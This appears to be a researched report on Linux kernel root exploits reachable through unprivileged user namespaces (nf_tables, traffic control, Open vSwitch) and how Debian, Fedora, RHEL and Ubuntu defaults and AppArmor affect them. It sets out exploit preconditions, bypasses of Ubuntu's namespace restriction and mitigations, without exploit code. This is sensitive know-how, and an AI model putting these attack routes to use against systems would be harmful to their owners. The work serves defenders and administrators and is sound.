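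FuzzingLabs demonstrated its exploit on RHEL 10 while preparing for the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. Sieber's exploit worked on Debian 12 and 13 and on Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04. *CVE-2026-23111* (Paganini, 2026) gives Exodus's reliability figures as above 99% on an idle machine and about 80% under heavy load. These rates are high for a kernel exploit, and an attacker who fails once can often try again after a reboot.

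Administrators had very different amounts of time to install a fix. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23111* (2026) lists a corrected kernel for RHEL 9 on April 6, ten days before FuzzingLabs published, and one for the extended-support branch of RHEL 10.0 on April 27, eleven days after a root exploit for RHEL 10 became public. In late August, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23111* (2026) still marked a kernel for machines with encrypted disks on Microsoft's Azure cloud as vulnerable.

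A distribution's age is a poor guide to whether it ever had the flaw. Ubuntu 20.04's standard kernel did not have it, but the newer 5.15 kernel that Ubuntu also offers for that release needed the fix, so two machines running Ubuntu 20.04 can differ in whether their kernels ever had the flaw. For Debian 11, by contrast, Debian's *CVE-2026-23111* lists the standard 5.10 kernel as vulnerable, including a recent security build, and an optional 6.1 kernel as fixed.

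### Which systems meet the four conditions

| Condition | What CVE-2026-23111 needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel contains the code | nf_tables, with the faulty 2023 change | RHEL 6 to 8, the standard kernel of Ubuntu 20.04, kernelCTF's long-term target |
| The module is available | nf_tables already loaded, or free to load on demand | Machines whose administrator has blocked the module |
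| Filters and policy permit the route | Creating namespaces and sending netlink messages | Containers whose seccomp filter blocks new user namespaces |
| The attacker can get the capability | CAP_NET_ADMIN over some network namespace | Machines where ordinary users cannot create user namespaces |

Before the patch, an ordinary login on Debian 12 or 13, Ubuntu 22.04 or RHEL 10 met all four conditions, since the public exploits worked there. But Ubuntu 24.04 restricts user namespaces with AppArmor, so Sieber's demonstration there required either a bypass of that policy or a machine with it turned off.

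SELinux, the security module on RHEL, did not stop FuzzingLabs from reaching the bug. Paganini reports that the exploit disabled SELinux enforcement once it could write to kernel memory. A security module has to block this kind of attack before it reaches the flawed code, because an attacker who can write to kernel memory can change the module too.

To reach the bug, an attacker must be able to create a user namespace or already hold CAP_NET_ADMIN. A program in a container with the usual default filter meets neither condition. Some accounts are therefore too broad. Miggo considers the bug reachable by any unprivileged user on an affected kernel, and The Hacker News lists a compromised container as a possible starting point for the attacker.

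Red Hat rates the flaw "Moderate", with a severity score of 7.0 out of 10, and describes unprivileged access through user namespaces as a "paranoid scenario". But Ubuntu gives it high priority because a local unprivileged user can become root. Given FuzzingLabs's exploit, Ubuntu's assessment fits RHEL 10 better than Red Hat's.

Administrators who can't yet install a new kernel can remove one of these conditions instead. Red Hat recommends preventing the nf_tables module from loading, which removes the second condition but isn't an option on a machine whose firewall needs the module. Restricting unprivileged user namespaces removes the fourth condition without affecting the firewall.

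### CVE-2024-1086 and ransomware

The Hacker News knew of no attacks that used CVE-2026-23111 when it reported on the bug in June 2026. An older nf_tables bug, CVE-2024-1086, has a worse history. An nf_tables rule that drops a packet can attach an error number to its verdict, and the kernel accepted numbers it should have rejected. Certain numbers made the kernel free the packet's memory and then continue as if the verdict were "accept", so it could free the same memory again. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, lists kernels from 3.15 up to 6.8 as affected. nf_tables first appeared in 3.13, so the flaw is nearly as old as the subsystem.

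Notselwyn, the researcher who found the bug, published a long analysis on March 26, 2024, two months after the fix. According to its abstract, reproduced in Openwall (2024), the exploit worked on kernelCTF's mitigation target, Debian and Ubuntu without a separate build for each kernel. Someone then reported on Red Hat's bug tracker that it also gave a root shell on RHEL 9.3, which was missing from Red Hat's page on the flaw.

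On May 30, 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2024-1086 to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal agencies until June 20 to deal with it. A week after the listing, *Active Exploitation Observed for Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (CVE-2024-1086)* (Cardillo, Serper and Sahu, 2024) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had also seen attackers targeting it.

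CISA did not at first connect the bug with ransomware, according to SC Media's *CISA adds Linux kernel flaw to KEV list*. The catalog entry, which GCVE reproduces, now lists ransomware use as "Known". *CISA Warns of Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability Exploited by Ransomware Gangs*, a November 2025 notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reported that CISA had confirmed the ransomware use. The notice says such gangs can use root access to disable security software, steal data and move on to other machines.

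This is good evidence that criminals use the kind of bug that wins bounties, since the bug they used here had won one. But it is only one case, and according to Security Affairs, CISA named no groups and gave no details of the attacks. Outsiders can't tell which distributions the victims ran, or whether the gangs used Notselwyn's exploit or wrote their own. The gangs seem likely to have copied his exploit, because the attacks that CISA and CrowdStrike reported came after it was public, and CrowdStrike had seen no evidence of exploitation when the flaw was disclosed.

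CISA advised administrators who could not patch to disable nf_tables if they did not need it, or to restrict access to user namespaces. The agency evidently expected attackers to go through user namespaces, as bounty entrants do.

### OtterRoot: from kernelCTF to ordinary distributions

OtterSec's account of its OtterRoot exploit shows that adapting an exploit from a bounty target to ordinary systems can take little work. The exploit used CVE-2024-26809, another nf_tables memory error, which a researcher called lonial con had discovered. The dates in 2024 were as follows.

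| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 21 | The patch becomes public |
| March 23 | OtterSec's researcher notices it while reading recent kernel changes |
| March 24 | An exploit works on kernelCTF's long-term target |
| March 26 | A second, "universal" exploit works on mainstream distributions |
| May 23 | The patch reaches Ubuntu and Debian |

The kernelCTF exploit depended on details of one kernel build, such as the addresses of certain functions. The researcher spent two days writing a second exploit that didn't need those details, rather than collecting them for every other kernel. The second exploit ran unchanged on all the systems tested.

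Ubuntu and Debian users remained exposed for 58 days after the universal exploit was ready, although the flaw was public and upstream developers had already fixed it. An attacker who reads kernel patches can therefore have something close to a zero-day without finding a bug. OtterSec was partly testing whether someone could keep such access indefinitely by moving from one newly fixed bug to the next, and concluded that distributions take long enough to ship fixes for this to work.

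The word "universal" in the exploit's title can only refer to systems that ship nf_tables and let an ordinary user create a user namespace.

### Why so many exploits use nf_tables

Zer0Con counted nearly 40 kernelCTF flags for nf_tables. The code may be unusually prone to memory errors, but the count could also be high because ordinary users can reach the code through a user namespace, distributions ship it by default, and researchers keep looking for bugs there.

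The case for error-prone code rests on the bugs themselves. Seven of them from recent years show what tends to go wrong.

| Bug | Mistake | About an object's lifetime? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6111 | The kernel left a catch-all element on a list and could free it repeatedly | Yes |
| CVE-2024-0193 | The kernel could deactivate a catch-all element twice | Yes |
| CVE-2024-26809 | The kernel freed the elements of a deleted set twice | Yes |
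| CVE-2026-23111 | The kernel did not restore a use counter after a failed batch | Yes |
| CVE-2026-23392 | The kernel freed an object after a failed setup while other code could still use it | Yes |
| CVE-2024-1086 | The kernel accepted an invalid number in a verdict | No |
| CVE-2023-35001 | The kernel accessed memory beyond the end of an array | No |

Five of the seven bugs are mistakes about when a configuration object is still in use. Three of those five involve catch-all elements: the 2026 bug and the ones described in Vulners' *CVE-2023-6111* and Mondoo's *CVE-2024-0193*. The seven are not a random sample, but the repetition is striking. Catch-all elements need their own code, which developers have to keep consistent with the code for ordinary elements through creation, deletion, commit and abort.

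Bugs in the handling of failures also recur. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23392* describes an error path that frees an object too soon. In the OtterRoot bug, the code that caused the double free was meant to clean up after aborted batches, and it was harmless as long as only the abort path could reach it. More than a year later, another change made it reachable from the commit path. Neither change was dangerous alone, which makes this sort of bug hard to catch in review.

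User namespaces let ordinary users exploit these errors, but that does not explain why nf_tables stands out, because much other networking code is reachable the same way. The packet-socket bug that Calif described also requires a capability from a user namespace, and it had been in the kernel since 2005. Traffic control is just as accessible, but it became popular with bounty entrants later than nf_tables did.

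nf_tables replaces several older firewall systems, including iptables, according to Ars Technica's *High-severity vulnerability in Linux caused by a single errant character* (2026). OtterSec adds that current versions of the iptables tool work through nf_tables, so distributions can hardly leave it out. The Hacker News reports that most desktops and many server builds ship both nf_tables and unprivileged user namespaces by default. These defaults explain why one bug could work on Debian, Ubuntu and RHEL, and why criminals would want it, but they explain less about the bounty, where an entrant needs nf_tables to be present only on Google's machine.

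Researchers' interest in nf_tables is well documented. NCC Group's *SETTLERS OF NETLINK* (2022) describes an nf_tables exploit that the company's researchers prepared for a contest but finished too late to enter. Dubroca surveyed public exploits before Pwn2Own 2023 to see which parts of the kernel others were attacking, and won with an nf_tables bug. STAR Labs published a guide to the subsystem the same year. OtterSec's researcher reused a technique from one of lonial con's earlier kernelCTF entries.

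Sieber found CVE-2026-23111 months after Google had dropped nf_tables from its long-term target, and FuzzingLabs thought nf_tables worth the effort for Pwn2Own in 2026. This suggests that nf_tables still had bugs to find, so the attention that rewards attracted may not fully explain the bugs found there. It is weak evidence, because other contests and buyers still pay for such bugs.

Scrutiny of complicated code can also lead to new bugs. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers reported a counting error in nf_tables, developers reworked the counting under pressure, and the repair introduced a new error. Access through a user namespace makes nf_tables bugs worth finding, and the complicated lifetimes of its objects are the best available explanation for why there are so many. Nobody has measured how many hours researchers spent on each subsystem, so it is unknown how much of nf_tables' lead over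 the others comes from researchers' habits. A packet socket bug that survived for twenty years suggests that code that attracts less research may still contain many bugs.

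## Debian, Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux: defaults and switches

Debian, Fedora and RHEL let ordinary users create user namespaces unless an administrator forbids it, which is why exploits for CVE-2026-23111 could run on standard installations. Two more bugs from the summer of 2026 were exploitable for the same reason. They also show that an open namespace policy doesn't help an attacker if the distribution's kernel lacks the flawed module.

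### How the defaults came about

Upstream Linux has let every user create user namespaces since 2013, but for years Debian reserved the feature for root by default. Its developers patched the kernel to add a setting called `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone`, with a default of 0. In April 2024, the Debian developer Simon McVittie told Solar Designer that Debian never got this setting into the upstream kernel because, as far as McVittie knew, an upstream maintainer had already rejected the patches behind it.

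Debian changed the default to 1, which enables unprivileged user namespaces, with its Linux 5.10 packages. A changelog dated December 17 credits the change to Ben Hutchings (Debian, 2020). A notice to users from the same week said that the benefits of sandboxing "probably" outweighed the risk. When Debian 11 was released in August 2021, Debian's *Issues to be aware of for bullseye* told users that the feature had matured and that the developers were now "confident" that the benefits outweighed the risk. Debian 13 keeps the same default.

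Fedora never had Debian's setting, according to a reply in the forum thread *Is "unprivileged_userns_clone" enabled in Fedora?* The clearest evidence that Fedora and RHEL allow unprivileged user namespaces by default comes from exploits that need a user namespace and worked without any change to the settings. Manizada (2026), in *OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531)*, reported tests of this kind on dozens of systems, including Fedora 40 to 44 and versions 9 and 10 of AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux, which closely follow RHEL.

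| System | Can ordinary users create user namespaces by default? | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 10 | No | Until the upgrade to Debian 11 | Debian's release notes |
| Debian 11 to 13 | Yes | Since August 2021 | Debian's release notes; Manizada's tests on 12 and 13 |
| Fedora 40 to 44 | Yes | At least since Fedora 40 (2024) | Manizada's tests |
| RHEL 9 | Yes | By 2024 | A user's report that the CVE-2024-1086 exploit worked on 9.3 |
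| RHEL 10 | Yes | By April 2026 | FuzzingLabs's exploit for CVE-2026-23111 |

### What each switch blocks, and what breaks

On all three distributions, `user.max_user_namespaces` limits how many user namespaces each user may have. Setting it to 0 stops everyone, including root, from creating new ones. Debian's older switch stops only ordinary users, which is often what an administrator wants, but Debian has deprecated it.

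In *Please reconsider enabling the user namespaces by default*, Hutchings (2020) did not want to maintain the extra patch forever. But the upstream switch's default value depends on how much memory the machine has, so a package can't ship a configuration file that simply restores it. In 2022 Matt Taggart proposed that Debian 13 drop the old switch. Debian's notes for a recent version of Bubblewrap, the sandboxing tool, still describe the old switch.

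Setting either switch to 0 breaks much the same desktop software. Debian warns that web browsers, Flatpak, GNOME's thumbnails and WebKitGTK (a library for displaying web pages) won't work. Bubblewrap can still run if the administrator makes it setuid root, so that it starts with root's powers whoever launches it. Debian notes that bugs in this arrangement have given ordinary users root before, citing CVE-2016-8659 and CVE-2020-5291. A setuid Bubblewrap also lacks some features, so the Flatpak version of Chromium doesn't work.

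An administrator can also restrict a single service with the RestrictNamespaces option in systemd, which starts and supervises services on all three distributions. Leadbeater (2023), in *New Linux kernel NetFilter flaw gives attackers root privileges*, points out that if an administrator sets this option for remote logins, a user might still run an exploit through the task scheduler, so every service needs checking.

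On Fedora and RHEL, SELinux offers finer control. Newer kernels check the SELinux policy before creating a user namespace, and the policy can grant or refuse the `user_namespace` permission to each type of program. RHEL 9 kernels lacked this check in December 2025. *selinux: Drop user_namespace create allow rules* (Brivio, 2025) removed the rules for this permission from a package for the RHEL 9 family because the policy failed to install with them.

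Even without that check, SELinux can make a namespace much less useful to an attacker. In May 2026 a Rocky Linux forum user ran recent exploits from two kinds of account and posted the results in *Running software under SELinux-confined users to protect against exploits*. An exploit for the Dirty Frag bugs gave root from an unconfined account, which SELinux barely restricts. Another exploit, Fragnesia, ran from a confined account. It created its user and network namespaces and appeared as root inside them, but failed because the system would not let it switch on a network interface. But ordinary logins on Fedora and RHEL are unconfined by default, so this protects only machines whose administrators have set up confined accounts.

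secureblue, a hardened version of Fedora, uses SELinux to restrict the creation of user namespaces. In the Fedora forum thread *Confining user namespaces with SELinux*, one participant suggested rewriting Bubblewrap to rely on SELinux alone, but doubted that anyone had tried.

### CVE-2026-53264: a traffic-control bug on CentOS Stream 9

STAR Labs published an exploit for CVE-2026-53264 in July 2026. The bug is in the kernel's handling of traffic-control actions, which determine what happens to a packet that matches a filter. One thread could free an action while another was still using it. According to The Hacker News (2026), vulnerable kernels go back to Linux 4.14, which came out in 2017.

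The exploit needs a user namespace and a kernel built with two options: CONFIG_NET_ACT_GACT, which provides basic actions such as dropping a packet, and CONFIG_NET_CLS_FLOWER, which matches packets by their headers. CentOS Stream 9, the public development version of RHEL 9, met all these conditions.

Lee Jia Jie, who wrote the exploit, reported that it succeeded in all ten test runs on a laptop, taking between 9 and 111 seconds. It contains addresses specific to one kernel package, so anyone targeting another has to rebuild it, and it may not be adaptable to some newer kernels. Lee has therefore shown the whole attack only on CentOS Stream 9. RHEL 9 and its rebuilds are the most likely other targets, because they use closely related kernels and have the same namespace default. *Mitigating CVE-2026-53264* (Van Der Wal, 2026) gave Rocky users workarounds three days after Lee's write-up.

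Upstream developers had already released the fix on June 1. According to a July 28 comment on Red Hat's bug tracker, however, Lee found that a CentOS Stream 9 build from July 6 was still vulnerable. Debian had fixed the kernels for its supported stable releases by July 28, while several Ubuntu kernels remained vulnerable.

Vendors disagreed about how serious the bug was. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53264* (2026) rates it "Moderate", with a draft score of 7.0 out of 10. The kernel's own CVE team gave it 7.8. SUSE gave it 5.5, counting only the possibility of a crash, which is hard to defend now that a root exploit exists. None of these scores measures how many machines meet the exploit's conditions, and The Hacker News found no public source for that number.

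According to The Hacker News, the upstream patch credits the earlier report of the bug to Kyle Zeng, a researcher who uses the name KyleBot. Infosecurity Magazine had mistakenly described KyleBot as an AI system. The two bug reports are therefore weaker evidence that AI systems find the same bugs than they first appeared.

### OVSwrap: one exploit on dozens of distributions

CVE-2026-64531, or OVSwrap, is a bug in the kernel part of Open vSwitch, a software network switch that mainly connects virtual machines. The kernel stored the length of certain instructions in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number above 65,535. A larger length wrapped around to a small one, and the kernel later treated data supplied by the attacker as its own instructions.

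This weakness was harmless for years because another check kept the total size well below the limit. *CVE-2026-64531* (Gayathri G, 2026) reports that kernel developers removed that check in March 2025 because it caused failures in large cloud installations. The discussion was about reliability, and nobody noticed that the check also prevented an attack.

Manizada's exploit needs the Open vSwitch module, the kernel's connection-tracking code with its FTP helper, and CAP_NET_ADMIN, which an ordinary user can get through a user namespace. A machine that doesn't use Open vSwitch may still be vulnerable, even if the module isn't currently loaded, because the kernel loads it on demand.

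Manizada's tests show which condition failed on the systems that resisted.

| Result | Systems | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable by default | Debian 12 and 13; Fedora 42 to 44; CentOS Stream, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux 9 and 10; Arch; Amazon Linux 2023 | All conditions hold |
| Exploitable after an ordinary update | Fedora 40 and 41 | The update brought in the faulty change |
| Not exploitable by default | Oracle Linux 8, 9 and 10 cloud images | The image does not contain the modules |
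| Not exploitable by default | Ubuntu 26.04; Arch with its hardened kernel | Ordinary users cannot create usable user namespaces |
| Not exploitable | Debian 11; Rocky Linux 8; openSUSE Leap 16.0; Amazon Linux 2; Ubuntu 18.04 and 20.04 | The kernel never received the faulty change |

Ubuntu 22.04 was exploitable by default too. So was 24.04, where Manizada got around an AppArmor restriction.

Manizada lists ten entries that resisted the exploit in their default state, including Linux Mint 21.3, which is not in the table. Seven had a kernel without the faulty change, two restricted namespaces, and one lacked the modules. For this bug, an old kernel was a more common reason for safety than a strict namespace policy. The entries cover different numbers of systems, so the proportions don't carry over to machines in use, but they suggest that the namespace default alone is not enough to judge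 reachability.

The kernel version number also does not always show whether a system is vulnerable. Upstream Linux 6.12 received the faulty change in release 6.12.20, but the openSUSE Leap 16.0 kernel, also based on 6.12, did not include it. Fedora 40 shipped with a safe kernel and became exploitable when users installed routine updates.

Fixes reached the upstream stable kernels on July 24, four days before Manizada published the exploit, but some distributions took longer to ship them. On August 1, Debian's *CVE-2026-64531* listed a fixed kernel for Debian 13 but not for Debian 12. Gayathri reported on August 6 that CloudLinux, which builds on AlmaLinux, still had no patched kernel for versions 9 and 10 and was offering a live patch instead.

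### When the module is missing

Oracle's cloud images offered the flawed kernel code only in an optional package. Installing the package and loading its modules made the images exploitable, with no change to the namespace settings. Administrators who run virtual machines may well have installed it, so anyone who treats Oracle Linux as a single target would misjudge whether some machines are exploitable.

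PinTheft, a root exploit from May 2026, depends even more on packaging. It needs io_uring and the modules for RDS, a specialized network protocol. HotHardware's *Hot on the Heels of Copy Fail* (2026) reports that Arch Linux enables this combination by default and other mainstream distributions do not.

An administrator can achieve much the same result by blocking a module from loading. Manizada recommends this for Open vSwitch on machines that don't need it. If the module is already loaded, the administrator also has to unload it or reboot. Unlike disabling user namespaces, blocking the module also stops a program that already holds CAP_NET_ADMIN, such as one in a container with extra privileges. But it covers only that module, while a namespace restriction covers every bug that an ordinary user can reach only through a namespace.

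### Should the default stay open?

Debian's argument for allowing unprivileged user namespaces by default is that sandboxing programs would otherwise need root privileges. McVittie describes this as a choice between two attack surfaces, since blocking namespaces protects the kernel from some attacks but means attackers could exploit tools such as Bubblewrap and Chromium's sandbox to gain root.

In June 2022, Philippe Cerfon asked Debian to go back to disabling unprivileged user namespaces by default. He listed six kernel vulnerabilities from 2019 to 2022 that the change would have mitigated, and said these were only the more recent ones. Debian did not make the change. Two years later, Cerfon complained that the project put a feature some users needed above everyone's security. Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* objects more broadly that user namespaces were built to give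 ordinary users powers that normally belong to root. Edera sells an alternative, but its point is correct, if incomplete.

Debian's claim that the feature had matured is a weak answer to Cerfon. The bugs in nf_tables, traffic control and Open vSwitch are in code that namespaces expose, not in the namespace code itself, and that exposed code has kept changing. OVSwrap became exploitable more than four years after Debian enabled unprivileged user namespaces by default.

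The sandboxing argument for leaving unprivileged user namespaces enabled is stronger, at least for desktops. A browser handles hostile web pages every day, whereas a local kernel exploit is useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine. Comparing the two known root bugs in Bubblewrap with Cerfon's six in the kernel gives only weak evidence for disabling the namespaces by default, because it leaves out the attacks that browser sandboxes stopped, and nobody has a good count of those.

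In 2022, Taggart argued for keeping user namespaces on desktops, which depend on them, and turning them off on machines that don't need them. Turning them off seems right for a server that runs no browsers, Flatpak applications or rootless containers, because such a server loses little. Fedora's defaults don't make this distinction, and Manizada's exploit worked on both the Workstation and Server editions.

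### Changes after the bugs of spring 2026

Several root exploits appeared in the spring of 2026, and developers responded mainly by restricting particular interfaces. *Disable in Kernel Crypto Userspace API (Phase 1)*, a proposal for Fedora 45, would block access to an interface that lets programs use the kernel's encryption code, except for programs known to need it. Upstream developers had deprecated the interface and begun removing parts of it because of its security risk. The proposal still needed approval from Fedora's engineering committee.

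Kernel developers also proposed a "Killswitch" that would let administrators disable a flawed kernel function until a patch was ready (Maruccia, 2026, *Newly disclosed "Dirty Frag" vulnerability left Linux exposed for nearly a decade*). Neither proposal would change who can create a user namespace. When Manizada published the OVSwrap results in late July, Debian, Fedora and the RHEL rebuilds still let unprivileged users create user namespaces by default.

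### Do the kernel's developers count these bugs as vulnerabilities?

The kernel's threat model implicitly supports counting them. Willy Tarreau wrote it and Linus Torvalds merged it on May 15, 2026, according to the file's *History log* (2026). The model excludes actions inside a user namespace that "do not bypass the restrictions imposed to the initial user", but an ordinary user who becomes root on the whole machine has bypassed those restrictions. The Linux kernel documentation also excludes misuse of a capability that someone already holds, but only if the person crosses no further boundary.

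Another exclusion covers settings that an administrator has loosened beyond the default. It shouldn't apply here, since upstream Linux lets ordinary users create namespaces by default. Near the end of the document, a sentence under functional and performance regressions rules out any issue that proper permissions and limits can mitigate. `user.max_user_namespaces` is such a limit, but applying that sentence to memory corruption would exclude a large class of root exploits that kernel developers treat as vulnerabilities, as the CVE numbers for CVE-2026-53264 and OVSwrap show.

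Not every vulnerability qualifies for private handling. The kernel's security list is for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit on a "correctly configured production system" and threaten many users, according to the Linux kernel documentation. OVSwrap fits that description well because it affected many default installations. Manizada reported it privately in June, and the Linux distributions agreed to an embargo. CVE-2026-53264 fits less clearly because its exploit has to be rebuilt for each kernel.

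In November 2026 Torvalds merged a revision of the reporting guide that expands a rule for bugs found with AI. According to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, developers fix such bugs in public, while the reporter sends the reproduction code privately to the maintainers. The guide's reason is that several researchers tend to find these bugs at once, often on the same day, so keeping them secret protects nobody. Manizada used language models in the research that led to OVSwrap, so a similar bug would now probably get a public fix without an embargo. Attackers who read kernel patches could then start work on an exploit before Debian or Red Hat had shipped a fixed kernel, and they would need only an ordinary account on a machine that allows unprivileged user namespaces.

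## Ubuntu: restricting user namespaces with AppArmor

Ubuntu is stricter about user namespaces than Debian, Fedora and RHEL. Since version 24.04, its security module, AppArmor, has denied ordinary programs capabilities in the user namespaces they create, unless the machine's administrator or Canonical, the company that develops Ubuntu, has exempted them. An exploit that simply creates a namespace and tries to write firewall rules therefore fails on a standard installation. Researchers have found ways around the restriction, though, and its strength varies between releases.

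### Why Canonical restricted namespaces

Ubuntu was the Linux target at the Pwn2Own contests of 2022 and 2023, and entrants at both contests used user namespaces to reach nf_tables bugs. Dubroca noted that researchers had found more than a dozen flaws in nf_tables over those two years.

In May 2023, after another netfilter bug became public, Tobias Heider of Canonical suggested on a security mailing list that only approved applications should be able to use unprivileged user namespaces. He hoped this would "drastically reduce the impact of similar bugs" (quoted by Leadbeater). Two weeks later, Murray (2023), in *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions via AppArmor in Ubuntu*, proposed making this restriction the default. Murray listed six kernel bugs from 2020 to 2022 that only root could have exploited if ordinary users had been unable to create user namespaces. Three were in netfilter,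 and the others were in the code for mounting filesystems, in packet sockets and in the user namespace code itself.

Loutfi (2023), in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*, also cited Google's June 2023 review of its bounty, in which 44% of the exploits required an unprivileged user namespace. That figure may overstate how many of the bugs depend on a namespace. Exploits of io_uring made up 60% of submissions, and the two shares add up to more than 100%, so some of these exploits probably used a namespace only for convenience.

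Canonical's kernels already had the same switch as Debian's, which turns off unprivileged user namespaces for everyone. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes that switch as an emergency measure because it breaks too many applications. Canonical wanted to decide which individual programs could use these namespaces.

### A hook for judging each new namespace

A Linux security module can intervene only at hooks, the points where the kernel calls it. Until Linux 6.1, released in December 2022, the kernel had no hook for creating a user namespace. Cloudflare contributed one, `userns_create`, so that it could attach its own rules written in eBPF. When a program requests a new user namespace, the kernel now first passes the request to the active security modules, any of which can refuse it. SELinux's `user_namespace` permission also depends on this hook. Upstream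 AppArmor did not yet support it in 2023, so Canonical added support through its own kernel patches, starting with the 6.2 kernel in Ubuntu 23.04.

A traffic-control bug that Cloudflare ran into in 2019 shows what such a hook can prevent. Its engineers were testing queueing disciplines, the parts of traffic control that decide which packet goes out next. They wanted to discard certain packets by sending them to a discipline called noqueue. Other disciplines supply a function that accepts packets, but noqueue does not. When the engineers placed noqueue underneath another discipline, the kernel tried to call the missing function and crashed.

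The crash looked like a minor problem, since only root could configure the machine's network this way. The engineers reported it to a kernel mailing list and opened a ticket. In 2022, after writing the hook, they went back through their old tickets and found that an ordinary user could cause the crash from a user namespace, using a virtual network interface, and bring down the whole machine. The bug became CVE-2022-47929. Cloudflare fixed it by making the kernel reject noqueue in that position, as the documentation already required.

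A security module that blocks creation of the namespace stops this attack. Such a policy would have protected machines during the three years when Cloudflare knew about the crash but nobody treated it as a security flaw. Canonical similarly presents its own restriction as protection against undiscovered kernel vulnerabilities.

### What AppArmor does in each release

An AppArmor profile sets out what a particular program may do, and a program without a profile is "unconfined". Murray planned to refuse a user namespace to every program unless its profile expressly allowed one. This would have broken browsers and other programs that build sandboxes, so Canonical's developers searched Ubuntu's packages for programs with a legitimate need for user namespaces. They gave most of these a profile that allows user namespaces and restricts nothing, and did the same for popular third-party software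 such as Chrome, Discord and Steam.

Ubuntu did not exempt some general-purpose tools, including bwrap, the command that runs Bubblewrap. Garcia explains in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* that any malicious program could have used these tools, if exempted, to start itself inside a namespace.

The restriction first appeared in Ubuntu 23.10, in October 2023, but administrators had to switch it on. Loutfi announced that a later update would enable it for all 23.10 users. That evidently never happened, because the release notes for 24.04 describe the feature as off by default in 23.10. Canonical enabled it in the development version of 24.04 in December 2023. The restriction soon broke part of Cockpit, a tool for managing servers, which used a namespace to isolate its web server and browser. John Johansen, who maintains AppArmor at Canonical, replied that this was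 intended and that the developers were still listing the programs that needed exemptions.

Canonical had relaxed the restriction by the time Ubuntu 24.04 came out in April 2024. AppArmor now lets an unconfined program create a user namespace but puts it under a default profile that denies it all capabilities inside the namespace. If the program then submits a firewall rule, it fails the kernel's CAP_NET_ADMIN check. Creationline, a Japanese IT company, found on 24.04 that an ordinary user could create a namespace but could not become root in it. If the default profile is missing, AppArmor refuses to create the namespace.

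| Release | What happens by default when an ordinary program without an exemption asks for a user namespace |
|---|---|
| 22.04 and earlier | It gets the namespace and full capabilities inside it |
| 23.10 | The same; if the administrator has enabled the restriction, AppArmor refuses the namespace |
| 24.04 and 24.10 | It gets the namespace, but AppArmor denies it capabilities |
| 25.04, 25.10 and 26.04 | As in 24.04, with tighter exemptions |
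| 26.10 | Presumably as in 26.04 |

The last row is an inference. Canonical released 26.10 on October 15, 2026, and every release since 24.04 has kept the restriction on.

Denying capabilities would stop the attack on CVE-2022-47929 just as well as refusing the namespace. The two approaches differ when a bug requires a namespace but no capabilities. One of Murray's examples, CVE-2022-24122, was a counting error that occurred when a program left a user namespace. An ordinary program could probably still trigger a bug of this kind on Ubuntu 24.04, but not on a system that refused the namespace.

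The AppArmor package enables the restriction, so the kernel version doesn't show whether it is on. Loutfi pointed out that installing a newer kernel on an older release would leave the restriction off, so a machine running Ubuntu 22.04 can have a recent kernel and no restriction. Administrators can also turn it off by setting `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns` to 0. Ubuntu's developers did this for the live session of 25.10, which lets people try Ubuntu without installing it. Launchpad's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd* records that desktop programs were failing there because the default profile was missing.

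### Three bypasses in 2025

The security company Qualys privately reported three ways around the restriction in January 2025 and made them public in March. *Qualys TRU Discovers Three Bypasses of Ubuntu Unprivileged User Namespace Restrictions* (Abbasi, 2025) reports that each let a local attacker create a user namespace with full capabilities. To take control of the machine, the attacker still needs a bug in the kernel code that those capabilities expose.

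The underlying weakness was that some exemptions were too broad. If an attacker can make an exempted program run their code, that code is exempt too, and standard installations included such programs. An unconfined program could also switch itself to a more permissive profile. Murray had foreseen this problem in 2023 and specified a kernel patch to prevent it. Canonical wrote the patch but turned the protection off by default before releasing 23.10. Ubuntu's *Make apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_unconfined opt-in* explains that the protection broke existing software, most notably LXD, Canonical's container manager.

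Canonical replied that the three bypasses were "not security vulnerabilities" but limits of an extra layer of protection. An attacker who used one would gain no more than most Linux distributions give every user by default. Canonical also argued that imperfect protection was better than none, and that the restriction still worked for applications that AppArmor properly confined. This is a reasonable view of how serious the bypasses were, but it is less reassuring when an attacker has a stolen login, because AppArmor does not confine an ordinary shell in that way.

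Canonical published settings that would block two of the three bypasses and planned to make them the default in later releases. Ubuntu 25.04 removed two broad exemptions and added a profile for Bubblewrap, according to its release notes. The profile lets Bubblewrap create a namespace and set up a sandbox, then denies capabilities to the program inside. Sandboxed programs keep much of the isolation that Debian's developers wanted to preserve, without access to the firewall code.

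A participant in the forum thread *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04* reported that Ubuntu had also enforced the rule against switching profiles since 25.04. The rule was still causing trouble for containers two and a half years after Canonical first turned it off. According to the thread, LXD resets the rule on startup, and in April 2026 the maintainer of Incus, a container manager derived from LXD, changed one set of Incus packages to do the same. Canonical warned in its reply to Qualys that LXD disables the whole namespace restriction while it is running. A server used for containers may therefore be less protected against its own local users than a newly installed desktop.

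### CrackArmor, flaws in AppArmor itself

In March 2026 Qualys disclosed nine vulnerabilities, which it named CrackArmor, in AppArmor's kernel code. Qualys' *CrackArmor* (2026) lists fixes for bugs including a missing bounds check, a double free and two race conditions. The most important flaw for user namespaces was CVE-2026-23268, which Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) calls a "confused deputy" problem. An ordinary user could trick a privileged program into changing AppArmor's policy, which only an administrator should be able to do. Qualys showed that a user could bypass the namespace restriction this way.

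On a machine that was not running containers, the attacker needed an account with a password and the help of a privileged program. System accounts that run services usually have no password, so an attacker who had taken over only a web server, for example, probably could not have used the attack on such a machine.

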